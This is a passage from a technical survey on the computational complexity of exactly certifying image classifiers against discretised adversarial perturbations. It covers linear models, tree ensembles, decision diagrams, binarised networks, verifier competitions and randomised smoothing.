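Stearns and Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis in 1990, nine years before ETH. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves satisfiability in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, where L is the length of the formula. Brunner and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to "Weak ETH", which replaces L with the number of variables n and considers only formulas with three literals per clause. The exponent of the new algorithms is smaller than n but, for large enough n, larger than n^0.99 or any other n^c with a fixed c < 1, so they do not contradict the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, no exact method can certify every network in 2^(m^0.99) steps, times a polynomial.

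Szeider proposed the k × k Clique Hypothesis, which concerns graphs with k colours and k vertices per colour. It states that finding a multicoloured clique takes as long as trying all kᵏ = 2^(k log k) choices, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The clique construction turns such a graph into a network with k pixels and k codewords. According to Molter, the hypothesis also restores the old bound on finding cliques, so it would again justify the claim by Froese and colleagues that listing the linear regions is essentially optimal.

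None of these assumptions is as secure as ETH seemed to be a year ago. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) lists several central hardness assumptions that algebraic algorithms refuted within weeks, and refutes another. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that researchers disagree on whether Weak ETH is a reasonable assumption. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis failed too, Brunner and colleagues would assume instead that the exponent must still grow at least as fast as some fixed power of L, perhaps a much smaller one.

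## Classifiers and perturbations for which large families are easy

A large family is hard to check only if the base classifier F can combine pixels in complicated ways and the attacker can choose many pixels separately. Otherwise, for example when a single choice by the attacker fixes many pixels at once, an exact answer can take seconds even if the family has too many members to list.

### Linear classifiers

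A linear classifier with two labels computes a score

s(u) = b + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

and outputs the correct label y if the score is positive. Each term depends on only one pixel. When every pixel has its own allowance, the attacker can make every term as small as possible at the same time, so the lowest score in the exact family is

b + Σ (over pixels i) min over c in R_i of w_i·c.

F is robust if and only if this number is positive.

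For example, take the codewords 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, a budget of ε = 0.1, and the score 6u₁ − 3u₂ + 9u₃ − 6.

| Pixel value | Reachable codewords | Possible terms | Smallest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1/3, 2/3 | 2, 4 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 0, 1/3 | 0, −1 | −1 |
| 0.85 | 2/3, 1 | 6, 9 | 6 |

The lowest score is 2 − 1 + 6 − 6 = 1, so F is robust. If the constant were −8 instead of −6, the lowest score would be −1. The attacker could then produce the mislabelled image (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), although the unaltered image rounds to (1/3, 1/3, 1) and has a score of 2.

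This took six small evaluations for a family of eight, only slightly fewer than checking every member, but the number of evaluations grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 photograph with 1,024 pixels and 300 colour codewords needs at most 307,200 evaluations, even if every pixel can become any codeword, which gives a family of 300¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 4 × 10²⁵³⁶ members. With ten labels, the certifier compares the score of y with each of the nine others. The difference between two linear scores is linear, so this takes nine such calculations.

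A linear classifier changes its answer when a weighted sum of pixels falls below a threshold, so it is enough to check the lowest sum the attacker can reach. In the two-ReLU networks that encode subset sum, the attacker must instead make the sum equal a target exactly.

The method still works if an arbitrary function g_i(c) replaces each product w_i·c, as in the additive classifiers of Bassan and colleagues. They found that if the inputs can take any whole number in a range whose limits are written in binary, the same check becomes coNP-hard for functions that are neural networks or boosted trees, but remains solvable in polynomial time for cubic splines.

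*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses the same decomposition without a codebook. Its classifier sums decision stumps, each of which compares one pixel with one threshold and outputs one of two numbers. Grouping the stumps by pixel gives one step function per pixel, and minimising each one separately gives the exact robust error under an ℓ∞ budget. The thresholds replace the codebook because they allow only finitely many combinations of stump outputs.

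### Trees and decision diagrams

A decision tree classifies an image by comparing one pixel at a time with a threshold until it reaches a labelled leaf. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Hongge Chen, Huan Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact algorithm for a single tree under an ℓ∞ budget that takes time proportional to the number of nodes. The images that reach a given leaf form a box, with one interval of permitted values for each pixel. The size of the smallest successful attack is therefore the distance from the image to the nearest box with a wrong label.

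With a codebook, the certifier checks each leaf with a wrong label by examining the pixels tested on the path to it. If each of these pixels has a reachable codeword that passes all the tests on that pixel, the exact family contains an image with those codewords, and F mislabels it. Otherwise, no member of the family reaches the leaf. A tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 1,000 of these checks for a family of any size.

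The certifier has to test the individual codewords, not the range between them. Suppose a leaf requires a pixel to be above 0.4 and at most 0.6, and the pixel's reachable codewords are 1/3 and 2/3. The range from 1/3 to 2/3 overlaps the leaf's interval, but neither codeword lies in it.

Certifying a single tree remains easy when the pixels share a budget. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) computes the distance to each leaf's box under any of the usual norms, in time proportional to the number of leaves times the number of pixels. Once we pick a leaf, the smallest change needed to each pixel is fixed, so we only have to compare the total with the budget.

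#### Paths that rejoin

A decision diagram works like a tree, except that different paths can lead to the same node, so it can be far smaller than an equivalent tree. To decide whether an odd number of m black-and-white pixels are white, a tree needs 2ᵐ leaves. A diagram needs only 2m − 1 tests (93 for m = 47). It tests the first pixel at one node and each later pixel at two, one for when the count of white pixels so far is odd and one for when it is even.

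To certify an image, we start at the top of the diagram and follow every branch that some reachable codeword allows. F is robust if and only if we never reach a wrong label. This method works only if the diagram is free, meaning that no path tests the same pixel twice. Otherwise we might follow a path that requires a pixel to be black at one test and white at a later one, which no image can satisfy. Without this restriction, certification is coNP-complete, because a diagram can test the clauses of a logical formula one after another.

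Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compute the smallest number of pixels that someone must flip to change the answer of a free diagram. They work upwards from the leaves. A leaf has cost 0 if its label differs from the original answer, and infinite cost otherwise. If node v tests pixel i and leads to v₀ when the pixel is 0 and to v₁ when it is 1, then

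cost(v) = min( cost(v₀) + [x_i = 1], cost(v₁) + [x_i = 0] ),

where a bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The cost at the top node is the answer, and the calculation takes linear time. In the odd-or-even diagram it is always 1, since flipping any pixel changes the answer. The family is easy to check, but F is robust on it only if no pixel can change.

Barceló and colleagues compare three kinds of classifier with binary inputs. Their results, in the terms used here, are:

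| Question | Free diagram | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do all settings of the changeable pixels get the same label? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Can at most t flips change the label? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| How many settings get a given label? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a linear classifier, the second question only requires sorting. The attacker flips the t pixels whose flips lower the score most, leaving out any that would raise it.

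For networks, the proof uses the problem of placing as few guards as possible at junctions to watch every street. Each junction becomes a pixel, with 1 for a guard, and each street becomes a clause requiring a guard on at least one of its ends. The smallest number of flips that turns an image of all 0s into one satisfying every clause equals the smallest number of guards.

Since free diagrams are easy to certify and networks are not, no polynomial-time procedure can translate every network into an equivalent free diagram unless P = NP.

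### Sums of trees

Random forests and boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees. Each tree is easy to check alone, but the worst leaf of one tree may require a dark pixel where the worst leaf of another requires a bright one.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that deciding whether any input gives a sum of decision trees a positive score is NP-complete. They turn each clause of a formula with C clauses into a small tree that tests whether each of the clause's variables is above 0.5. The tree outputs −C if the clause is false and 1 if it is true. If all the clauses are true, the sum is C. One false clause lowers it to −C + (C − 1) = −1, and each further false clause lowers it more. For the formula (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c), setting a, b, c to 0, 1, 0 gives a sum of 3, while 0, 0, 0 makes the first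 clause false and gives −1. Because every threshold is 0.5, the proof works unchanged for images discretised to the codewords 0 and 1.

Hongge Chen and colleagues describe more exactly where the difficulty lies. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d input features, exact verification takes time at most proportional to the smaller of

nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ.

The first bound counts the ways to choose one leaf from each tree. If every two of the chosen leaves' boxes overlap, all the boxes share a point, so checking the leaves in pairs is enough. The same holds for greyscale codewords, because each leaf allows an unbroken run of them. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each give at most a million combinations, but 200 trees with eight leaves each give about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. Exact verification therefore takes polynomial time if either the number of trees or the number of features is fixed.

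Their algorithm for large ensembles is not exact. It combines the trees in small groups, finds the compatible leaves within each group, and adds up the groups' worst values without checking for conflicts between groups. The resulting certificate is sound. On a boosted ensemble of 200 trees trained to be robust on MNIST, the algorithm certified 78% of the test images at ε = 0.2 and took 12.6 seconds per image. Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method, which uses integer programming, took about ten minutes per image. The faster algorithm certified an average radius of 0.253, compared with an exact average of 0.264 on a smaller sample of 50 images.

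Training can also remove the conflicts between trees. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, require that whenever two trees test the same feature, their thresholds for it lie more than 2ε apart. An attacker with budget ε can then push a feature across a threshold in at most one tree. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the certifier can pick the worst reachable leaf of each tree separately and add up the results, which takes linear time. To train such ensembles, they modified LightGBM to skip any threshold too close to one that an earlier tree uses.

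In a coarse codebook, the same separation keeps two boundaries of a pixel from both being within reach. If a codebook discretises the input before the trees, a threshold between two codewords has the same effect as one at their midpoint. With only two codewords, each pixel has a single boundary, so the condition allows only one tree to use that pixel.

### Shared budgets and the knapsack problem

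A linear classifier can become hard to certify if the pixels share a budget and some use more of it than others when switched. Suppose there are two codewords, 0 and 1. Switching pixel i then requires changing it by a_i, its distance to the midpoint, and lowers the score by g_i. Under an ℓ1 budget of ε, the attacker wants the set of pixels with the largest total g_i whose total a_i is at most ε. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

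Choosing pixels by largest gain, or by best ratio of gain to cost, can miss the best total. Suppose the earlier three pixels at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, whose costs are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, have gains of 6, 8 and 10. With ε = 0.26, taking the largest gain first selects the third pixel and leaves no room for another, for a total of 10, while the first two pixels together give 14. With ε = 0.36, taking the best ratio first selects the first two pixels, for a total of 14, while the last two also fit and give 18.

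Any knapsack problem can be written in this form. We represent each item by a pixel, place the pixel below the midpoint at a distance proportional to the item's weight, and choose the pixel's coefficient so that switching it lowers the score by the item's value. Finding an attack is therefore NP-complete for linear classifiers with a codebook and an ℓ1 budget. Wang and colleagues use the same idea to prove that exact verification of stump ensembles is NP-complete for every ℓp norm with p strictly between 0 and infinity.

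Rounding causes this hardness. Without a codebook, an attacker with an ℓ1 budget changes the pixel with the largest coefficient as much as possible, then the pixel with the next largest, and so on. Rounding to a codebook undoes any change that stops short of the midpoint between two codewords, so the attacker has to choose which pixels to switch from one codeword to another.

#### When dynamic programming works

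If all costs are whole numbers of modest size, a table solves the problem exactly. Let B(j, q) be the largest gain possible from the first j pixels at a total cost of at most q. It is 0 for j = 0, and after that

B(j, q) = max( B(j − 1, q), B(j − 1, q − a_j) + g_j ),

where the second option is available only if a_j ≤ q. The last entry is the attacker's best total gain, and F is robust if and only if the original score minus this gain is still positive. With more than two codewords, each pixel offers several pairs of cost and gain, and the table allows at most one of them.

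Image files suit this method because, if the attacker must submit stored values, every change is a whole number of steps. Changing a pixel from 120 to 128, for example, uses eight steps. An ℓ1 budget of 2,550 steps, enough to turn ten pixels from black to white, gives a table of about two million entries for an MNIST digit. An ℓ2 budget limits the sum of squared steps instead. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 is 127.5 steps, or 16,256 squared steps after rounding down, so the table for 3,072 values has about 50 million entries. An ordinary computer can fill in either table quickly.

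The problem remains NP-complete in general because the table grows with the budget's numerical value, while the instance grows only with the budget's number of digits. Calzavara and colleagues use such a table for their separated trees and multiply non-integer costs by a power of ten. They note that discretising the features keeps this factor small. If the table is still too large, they round the costs down and the budget up, which can reject a robust input but never misses an attack.

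They also state that verification is NP-hard for these trees when the budget limits the number of changed features. Their own algorithm rules this out unless P = NP, because the budget never needs to exceed the number of features and the table therefore has polynomial size. The proof mistakenly represents a whole number s by s separate features, which is exponential in the number of digits of s.

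### One value for many pixels

Some perturbations can produce only a tiny fraction of the images in the product. Suppose the attacker can brighten or darken the whole image by the same amount, up to ε, and the codewords are 0 and 1. As the amount increases from −ε to ε, each changeable pixel crosses the midpoint once. A digit with 47 changeable pixels therefore produces at most 48 distinct rounded images, although its exact family under an ℓ∞ budget has 2⁴⁷ members. Running any classifier F on all 48 shows whether F is robust to these changes.

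Goyal and Dutta study an attacker who covers a rectangular window with a single colour c, which can be any real number. Their classifier is a binarised network that receives the pixels without rounding. For a fixed window, the sum computed by unit j in the first layer is

p_j·c + q_j,

where p_j is the total weight of the covered pixels and q_j comes from the rest of the image and the unit's offset. The sum changes sign at most once, at c = −q_j/p_j. Later layers receive only the signs from the first layer, so they cannot change their outputs at any other value of c. With N units in the first layer, at most N breakpoints divide the possible colours into at most N + 1 intervals, and the label is constant inside each.

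The paper's example is a six-pixel image with the last four pixels covered in colour c. The two units in the first layer compute 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, so the breakpoints are −1 and −1.5. The remaining layers give the third label for c below −1.5, the first label from −1.5 up to −1, and the third label from −1 upwards. (The paper's table gives the first label for the lowest interval because of an arithmetic slip in the third layer.) A certifier that tried only very dark and very bright colours would miss the narrow interval in between.

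The algorithm in the paper can also miss an interval. It tests each breakpoint and one colour below them all, assuming that the label at a breakpoint also holds just above it. This assumption fails for a unit that computes 1 − c, which outputs +1 at c = 1 and −1 for any larger c. The algorithm would test 1 and 0.9, but no colour above 1. Testing every breakpoint and one colour inside every interval fixes this, with at most 2N + 1 runs per window position. The paper also estimates the running time by multiplying the widths of all the layers. That product would grow exponentially with depth, but a run actually takes time proportional to the number of connections. With both corrections, the algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time, as the paper claims.

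If the covering colour must come from a codebook, the certifier doesn't need breakpoints and works for any classifier F. A 5 × 5 window fits into a 28 × 28 image in 576 positions, so trying all 256 stored greys in each position takes 147,456 runs of F.

Some cases fall between a single colour and the separate choice for every pixel that makes the problem NP-complete. If the attacker divides the window into g fixed patches and chooses one of k codewords for each, every window position has kᵍ possible images. This number grows exponentially with the number of patches but does not depend on how many pixels they cover.

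### Rotations and shifts

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applies enumeration to changes such as rotation, shifting and blurring. Its tool, VeriVis, relies on pixels having whole-number positions. As an image turns, each pixel moves along a circle, and VeriVis rounds its position to the nearest grid point. The rounded position changes only when the pixel crosses a line halfway between two neighbouring rows or columns. If we list the angles at which any pixel crosses such a line, the rotated image stays the same between consecutive angles, so a single test covers each interval.

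For an image with n pixels, they bound the number of distinct results as follows:

| Change | Distinct images, at most proportional to |
|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast | a constant |
| Shifting | n |
| Rotation, scaling | n² |
| Shearing | n³ |

The bound for rotation is looser than necessary. A circle crosses each straight line at most twice, and a square image has only about 2√n lines between its rows and columns. Each pixel therefore has at most about 4√n crossings, so the total grows at most in proportion to n^1.5. The paper's own counts agree with this. For rotations between −2° and 2°, there are at most 95,496 critical angles for a 224 × 224 image and 225,552 for a 299 × 299 image. The count increases by a factor of 2.36, compared with 2.38 for growth proportional to n^1.5 and 3.17 for growth proportional to n².

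An attacker who can change every stored value of the smaller image by one step has up to 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ ≈ 10⁷¹⁸²⁰ options. Checking all the rotations for the large network VGG-19 took Pei and colleagues about 12 minutes per image on a laptop. VeriVis needs only the network's outputs, so they could also test commercial image-recognition services.

A classifier can fail to be robust even when the family of perturbations is small. Reflecting a photograph can produce only three new images, but the network MobileNet kept its top label under all three for just 32.8% of 100,000 test photographs.

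These counts assume that each pixel keeps its value as it moves. Many programs instead blend the values of neighbouring pixels, so brightness varies smoothly with the angle. The number of distinct images is still polynomial after rounding to stored values, because between two crossings a blended pixel's value can pass each of the 255 boundaries between stored values only a few times.

Combining several changes multiplies their counts. Pei and colleagues tested up to 400 shifts and 200 brightness levels, and combining these with the rotations of a 224 × 224 image would give about 7.6 billion possibilities. VGG-19 took 5.9 milliseconds per image, so checking them all would take more than a year. If the attacker can also change every pixel separately after the rotation, each rotated image has its own exact family, and certifying even one of these families can be as hard as it is without the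 rotation.

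## Certifying networks without enumerating the family

The exact shortcuts for linear classifiers and single trees do not extend to general neural networks. If the family is too large to list, a verifier must check many members at once. The methods that do this produce false alarms or have unpredictable running times, and one of them certifies a different classifier from the original.

### Replacing codewords with intervals

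The simplest method replaces each list of reachable codewords with the interval from its smallest codeword to its largest. If a pixel can become 0 or 1, the verifier allows every value from 0 to 1. The resulting box contains the whole family, and ordinary tools for continuous inputs can bound the network's scores over it. The method is sound because if the correct label has the highest score everywhere in the box, it also has the highest score on every member of the family.

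But it can reject robust networks. Take a network with one pixel, the codewords 0 and 1, and the score

1/4 − ReLU(u − 1/2) − ReLU(1/2 − u),

where a positive score means a wrong label. The two ReLU units add up to the distance between u and 1/2, so the network errs only when u lies strictly between 1/4 and 3/4. At both codewords the score is −1/4, so F is robust on the family. The interval also contains 1/2, where the score is 1/4. Every sound method must therefore reject this network on the interval, however precise it is. The half-valued point in the satisfiability example causes the same trouble.

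Further errors come from the way a verifier computes its bounds. Interval arithmetic computes each unit's range from the ranges of its inputs and ignores that several units may depend on the same pixel. For example, ReLU(u) + ReLU(1 − u) − 3/2 equals −1/2 for every u from 0 to 1. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1/2 and raises a false alarm.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared pixel by bounding each unit above and below with linear functions of the input. Here the two units are exactly u and 1 − u, so the method finds the correct total. If a unit can be either on or off within the box, no linear function matches it everywhere, and the errors can grow from layer to layer.

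A failed check often produces a candidate adversarial image. As Meng and colleagues explain, the verifier then has to test the candidate on the real system and, if it is harmless, refine its model and try again. A codebook makes this test easy, because one run of F decides whether the candidate is a real violation if all its values are reachable codewords. If some are not, the verifier can split a pixel's interval into its separate codewords. In the one-pixel network, checking u = 0 and u = 1 separately proves robustness.

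### Splitting the family

Splitting every pixel would amount to enumeration, but the verifier can stop splitting a part of the family as soon as its bounds settle that part. The small subset sum network from earlier adds up pixels with weights 3, 5 and 8 and errs only if the sum is within 1/2 of the target, 7. Over the whole box the sum runs from 0 to 16, so the bounds cannot rule out an error. The verifier can proceed as follows.

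1. Set the pixel with weight 8 to 1. The sum is now at least 8, which settles four members.
2. Set it to 0 instead, and set the pixel with weight 5 to 0 as well. The sum is at most 3, which settles two more.
3. Set the pixel with weight 5 to 1. The sum runs from 5 to 8, so the verifier has to try both values of the last pixel. The sums are 5 and 8, and neither is 7.

Four checks replace eight runs of F. The saving can be much greater in larger families. With 47 changeable pixels and two codewords, a bound that succeeds after ten pixels are fixed certifies 2³⁷ members, or about 137 billion.

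There is no guarantee that a bound will succeed early. Suppose that each of the 47 pixels has weight 2 and the target is 47. The sum is always even, so F never errs on the family. But the range of possible sums contains 47 until the verifier has set either 24 pixels to 1 or 24 pixels to 0. The search is like a series of games that ends when one side has won 24, and there are

C(48, 24) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹³

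ways such a series can go. The verifier therefore needs 3.2 × 10¹³ checks, compared with 1.4 × 10¹⁴ members. Choosing the pixels in a different order does not help, because they are all alike. A solver that notices that the sum is even finishes immediately, so a great deal depends on which patterns a solver can recognise.

### Solvers for binarised networks

Binarised networks suit Boolean satisfiability solvers because each hidden unit only counts how many of its inputs are true, after negating some of them, and compares the count with a threshold. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) presented an exact translation of such networks into Boolean formulas, to its authors' knowledge the first for any deep network.

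Jia and Rinard went further and built the counting rule into the solver itself. Their solver repeats three steps:

- It chooses a value for an undecided variable, such as a pixel.
- It works out what follows. If a unit needs three true inputs and already has three, its output is 1 regardless of the rest.
- If it reaches a contradiction, it traces which choices were responsible and adds a rule against repeating them.

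A contradiction here means that no adversarial image is consistent with the solver's choices. If the choices that caused it are "pixel 4 is white" and "pixel 9 is black", the new rule excludes a quarter of all combinations of pixel values, most of which the solver has never checked.

Jia and Rinard tested networks with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, and compared their results with published ones for real-valued networks of the same layout. In both cases the solver had at most 120 seconds per image. The times below are averages and include the time spent building the formula.

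| Images and budget | Binarised: time | Binarised: certified | Real-valued: time | Real-valued: certified | Real-valued: timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.11 s | 91.68% | 157 s | 95.6% | 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.12 s | 77.59% | 204 s | 59.6% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.18 s | 30.49% | 366 s | 41.4% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.18 s | 22.55% | 422 s | 19.8% | 5.4% |

The solver finished on every binarised network, and solving took less than a hundredth of a second on average. The families were far too large to enumerate. With the rounding step of 2ε that Jia and Rinard propose for adversarial training, the family of a CIFAR-10 image has up to 2³⁰⁷² ≈ 6 × 10⁹²⁴ members.

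The solver's speed depends heavily on how the networks were trained. One set of MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 differed only in the penalty on large thresholds in the hidden units. Without the penalty, the average threshold was 148, and the solver took 2,443 seconds per image on a sample of 40, reaching its one-hour limit on at least one. With the strongest penalty, the average threshold was 2.7, and the solver took 0.005 seconds. When a unit's threshold is low, a few of its inputs are enough to determine its output, so the solver can deduce more from each value it chooses.

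The distribution of the zero weights across layers also affected solving time. Two smaller networks had almost the same share of zero weights, 81% and 84%, but in the first the zeros were concentrated in one large layer. The solver took 756 seconds per image on that network and 0.002 seconds on the other.

Making a network easier to verify can reduce its accuracy. The strongest threshold penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.88% to 96.26% on MNIST, and from 53.91% to 35.17% on CIFAR-10.

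### General-purpose verifiers

For a network with ReLU units, an integer-programming solver can represent each two-valued pixel and the on-off state of each unit by a variable that must be 0 or 1. It first lets these variables take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that is quick to solve and gives a bound on the score. If the bound is too weak, the solver fixes one of the variables and solves the linear program again. The fastest current verifiers use the same kind of search but compute their bounds by linear bound propagation on graphics processors.

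Most of these verifiers expect continuous inputs. We can still pose a question about codewords by reusing the distance terms from Sälzer and Lange's proof in a second output,

Σ (over pixels i) ( 1/2 − |u_i − 1/2| ),

and asking only for violations where this output is at most 0. Over the box, that happens only if every pixel is exactly 0 or 1. The extra output removes the false alarms at intermediate values, but it gives the verifier more units to branch on.

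*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 test networks built in this way from random logical formulas with 2 to 100 variables. The correct answers are known in advance, so the set can expose unsound verifiers.

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, nearly all with continuous inputs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

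Three verifiers solved all 186 problems about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs, within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Some of these problems originally took days. The results also show how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that computes bounds but never splits, proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, while the best verifiers proved all 139.

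Image classifiers are harder to certify. α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 problems on two networks that classify CIFAR-100 photographs and have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. The test excluded images that a simple bound could certify.

Verifiers can time out even on networks trained for verification. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such networks, using 10,000 test images for each and allowing 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 checks did not finish. The worst case was a wide network for CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, where 60.28% of the images were certified and 14.33% timed out. Its robust accuracy on those images therefore lies between 60.28% and 74.61%.

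Bugs in a verifier's code can also make its answers unreliable. The competition recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed verifier that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every claim of robustness to come with a proof that a separate program can check. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a solver that writes such proofs for binarised networks and a formally verified program that checks them.

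### Budgets on the number of changed pixels

When an attacker may change at most t pixels, a box around the allowed images is useless because it contains every possible image. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found an exact description of the convex hull, a much smaller region. It is the smallest set without dents or holes that contains all the allowed images.

They measure how far each pixel has moved as a share of the distance to the end of the scale in that direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving a pixel from 0.4 to 0.7 counts as 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. They prove that the convex hull contains exactly those images whose values stay on the scale and whose shares add up to at most t.

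A verifier can find the minimum of a linear function over this region without constructing it. It computes the most that each pixel could lower the function and adds up the t largest reductions. In the paper's example, the scale runs from −1 to 1, the image is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), t is 2, and a hidden unit computes

2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃.

The unit's value on the unaltered image is 3.95. Changing the three pixels could lower it by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. A box lets all three change, which gives a lower bound of −12. The convex hull allows only the two largest reductions, so its bound is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. At the output of the small network, the lower bound is −1 with the box and 0.05 with the hull, so only the hull proves that the output stays positive.

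The rule also works with a codebook if the verifier takes each pixel's largest reduction over its codewords. The bound is exact for a linear function, but the hull still contains images that no attacker can produce. If two pixels are at 0 and only one may switch to 1, the hull includes the image with both pixels at 1/2. A network that errs only on that image would cause a false alarm, like the one-pixel network.

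On its own, the method is often too imprecise even for t = 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared it with an exact verifier on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks. The method certified 94 of the 97 robust images for a fully connected MNIST network, but did much worse for the seven convolutional networks. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Network | Robust images | Certified with the hull |
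|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarially trained | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 94 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 61 | 0 |

It is more useful inside CoVerD, an exact verifier that divides the problem into groups of pixels. A 28 × 28 image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, too many to check separately, but certifying one group of 200 pixels certifies all 1,313,400 such sets within it. CoVerD chooses the groups so that every set of t pixels lies in at least one, and splits any group it cannot certify into smaller ones.

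Originally, CoVerD had to let every pixel in a group change at once. With the convex hull, it can limit the changes to t pixels, so it certifies larger groups and needs fewer of them. This made it between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The tests ran on eight graphics processors with a limit of five hours per image, and some still timed out.

### Averaging over random changes

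Randomised smoothing avoids the search by certifying a different classifier, built from F. For black-and-white images, the version by Lee and colleagues makes noisy copies of the input by keeping each pixel with probability α and flipping it otherwise. The smoothed classifier returns the label that F gives most often to these copies. The method doesn't depend on F's structure, so it works for networks of any size.

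To see where the guarantee comes from, suppose that F gives the correct label y to a share p of the noisy copies of an image. The attacker then flips one pixel. A noisy copy shows the original value of that pixel with probability α before the attack and 1 − α after it. In the worst case, F's correct answers are concentrated on copies that show the original value, because the attack makes those copies rarer. If p is greater than α, all such copies get the label y, together with a share p − α from the other copies, which become α/(1 − α) times as common. After the attack, the probability of y is therefore at least

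(1 − α) + (p − α)·α/(1 − α).

For α above 1/2, this exceeds 1/2 whenever

p > 1 − (1 − α)/(2α).

With α = 0.8, y remains the most likely label after any single flip if p is above 0.875, and after any two flips if p is above about 0.969. Lee and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the threshold for any number of changes and any number of pixel values. The algorithm takes under a second for MNIST and about four days for large ImageNet photographs, but the result can be reused for every image and network.

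Computing p exactly would mean adding up F's answers over all possible noisy copies, a counting problem like those that are #P-complete for neural networks. Lee and colleagues instead sampled 100,000 copies and used a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. The bound behind each certificate therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.

On black-and-white MNIST digits, they certified 92.1% of the test images against one flip, 77.4% against two and 9.7% against seven. An exhaustive search found that the true figures for one and two flips were 95.4% and 92.6%. The certified figures are lower because the certificate uses only p, so it has to hold for every classifier with that p. On ImageNet, where a change affects one colour channel of one pixel, they certified 53.8% of the images against one change and 17.6% against seven.

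These guarantees are too weak for a typical ℓ∞ family. The median MNIST digit has 47 changeable pixels, so the certificate would have to cover 47 flips. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the label y, the lower bound on p would be about 0.99993, which at α = 0.8 certifies only nine flips. Flipping more pixels at random raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise. Zhang and Liang designed their random rounding for ℓ∞ budgets, but on large photographs it could certify only tiny budgets.

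Smoothing also changes what the user has to deploy. To benefit from the certificate, the system must classify every image by running F on many noisy copies and taking a vote, because the certificate does not cover F(T(x)), the answer from a single run on the rounded image.

### Certifying a continuous region with a grid

Discretisation can also help certify a classifier that does not round its inputs. The verifier checks a grid of points, then covers the gaps between them using a limit on how fast the scores can change. This limit replaces DLV's assumption that nothing unexpected happens between neighbouring grid points.

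Define the margin at z as the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. Suppose that the margin changes by at most L·d when no pixel changes by more than d. Divide each pixel's range, from x_i − ε to x_i + ε, into q equal parts and place a grid point at the centre of every cell. No point in the region is then more than ε/q from a grid point in any pixel. If the margin is at least γ at every grid point, it stays positive everywhere as long as

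L·ε/q < γ.

The smallest q that works is the first whole number above Lε/γ. For an image with n pixels, the number of grid points is

N = qⁿ = ( ⌊Lε/γ⌋ + 1 )ⁿ.

If Lε is less than γ, one run of F on the original image is enough. Otherwise the grid grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For example, if L = 10, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.4, then Lε/γ is 2.5, so each pixel needs three values.

| Pixels | Grid points | Time at a million runs a second |
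|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 58 minutes |
| 47 | 2.7 × 10²² | 840 million years |
| 784 | 1.2 × 10³⁷⁴ | – |

Choosing the points more cleverly cannot avoid this growth if the verifier uses only L and the outputs of F. Suppose the margin is γ at every checked point, and some point z is at least γ/L away from all of them. The margin could still fall to 0 at z and be consistent with L and the outputs at the checked points. Cubes of side 2γ/L centred on the checked points must therefore cover the whole region, which has side 2ε. Comparing volumes shows that this takes at least (Lε/γ)ⁿ points.

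The verifier also needs a valid L. One way to get one is to add up the absolute weights entering each unit, take the largest total in each layer, and multiply these totals across the layers. The product limits how fast a single score can change. The margin is the difference between two scores, so twice the product is a valid L. This L is often much larger than necessary, and a tenfold overestimate can multiply the size of the grid by about 10ⁿ.

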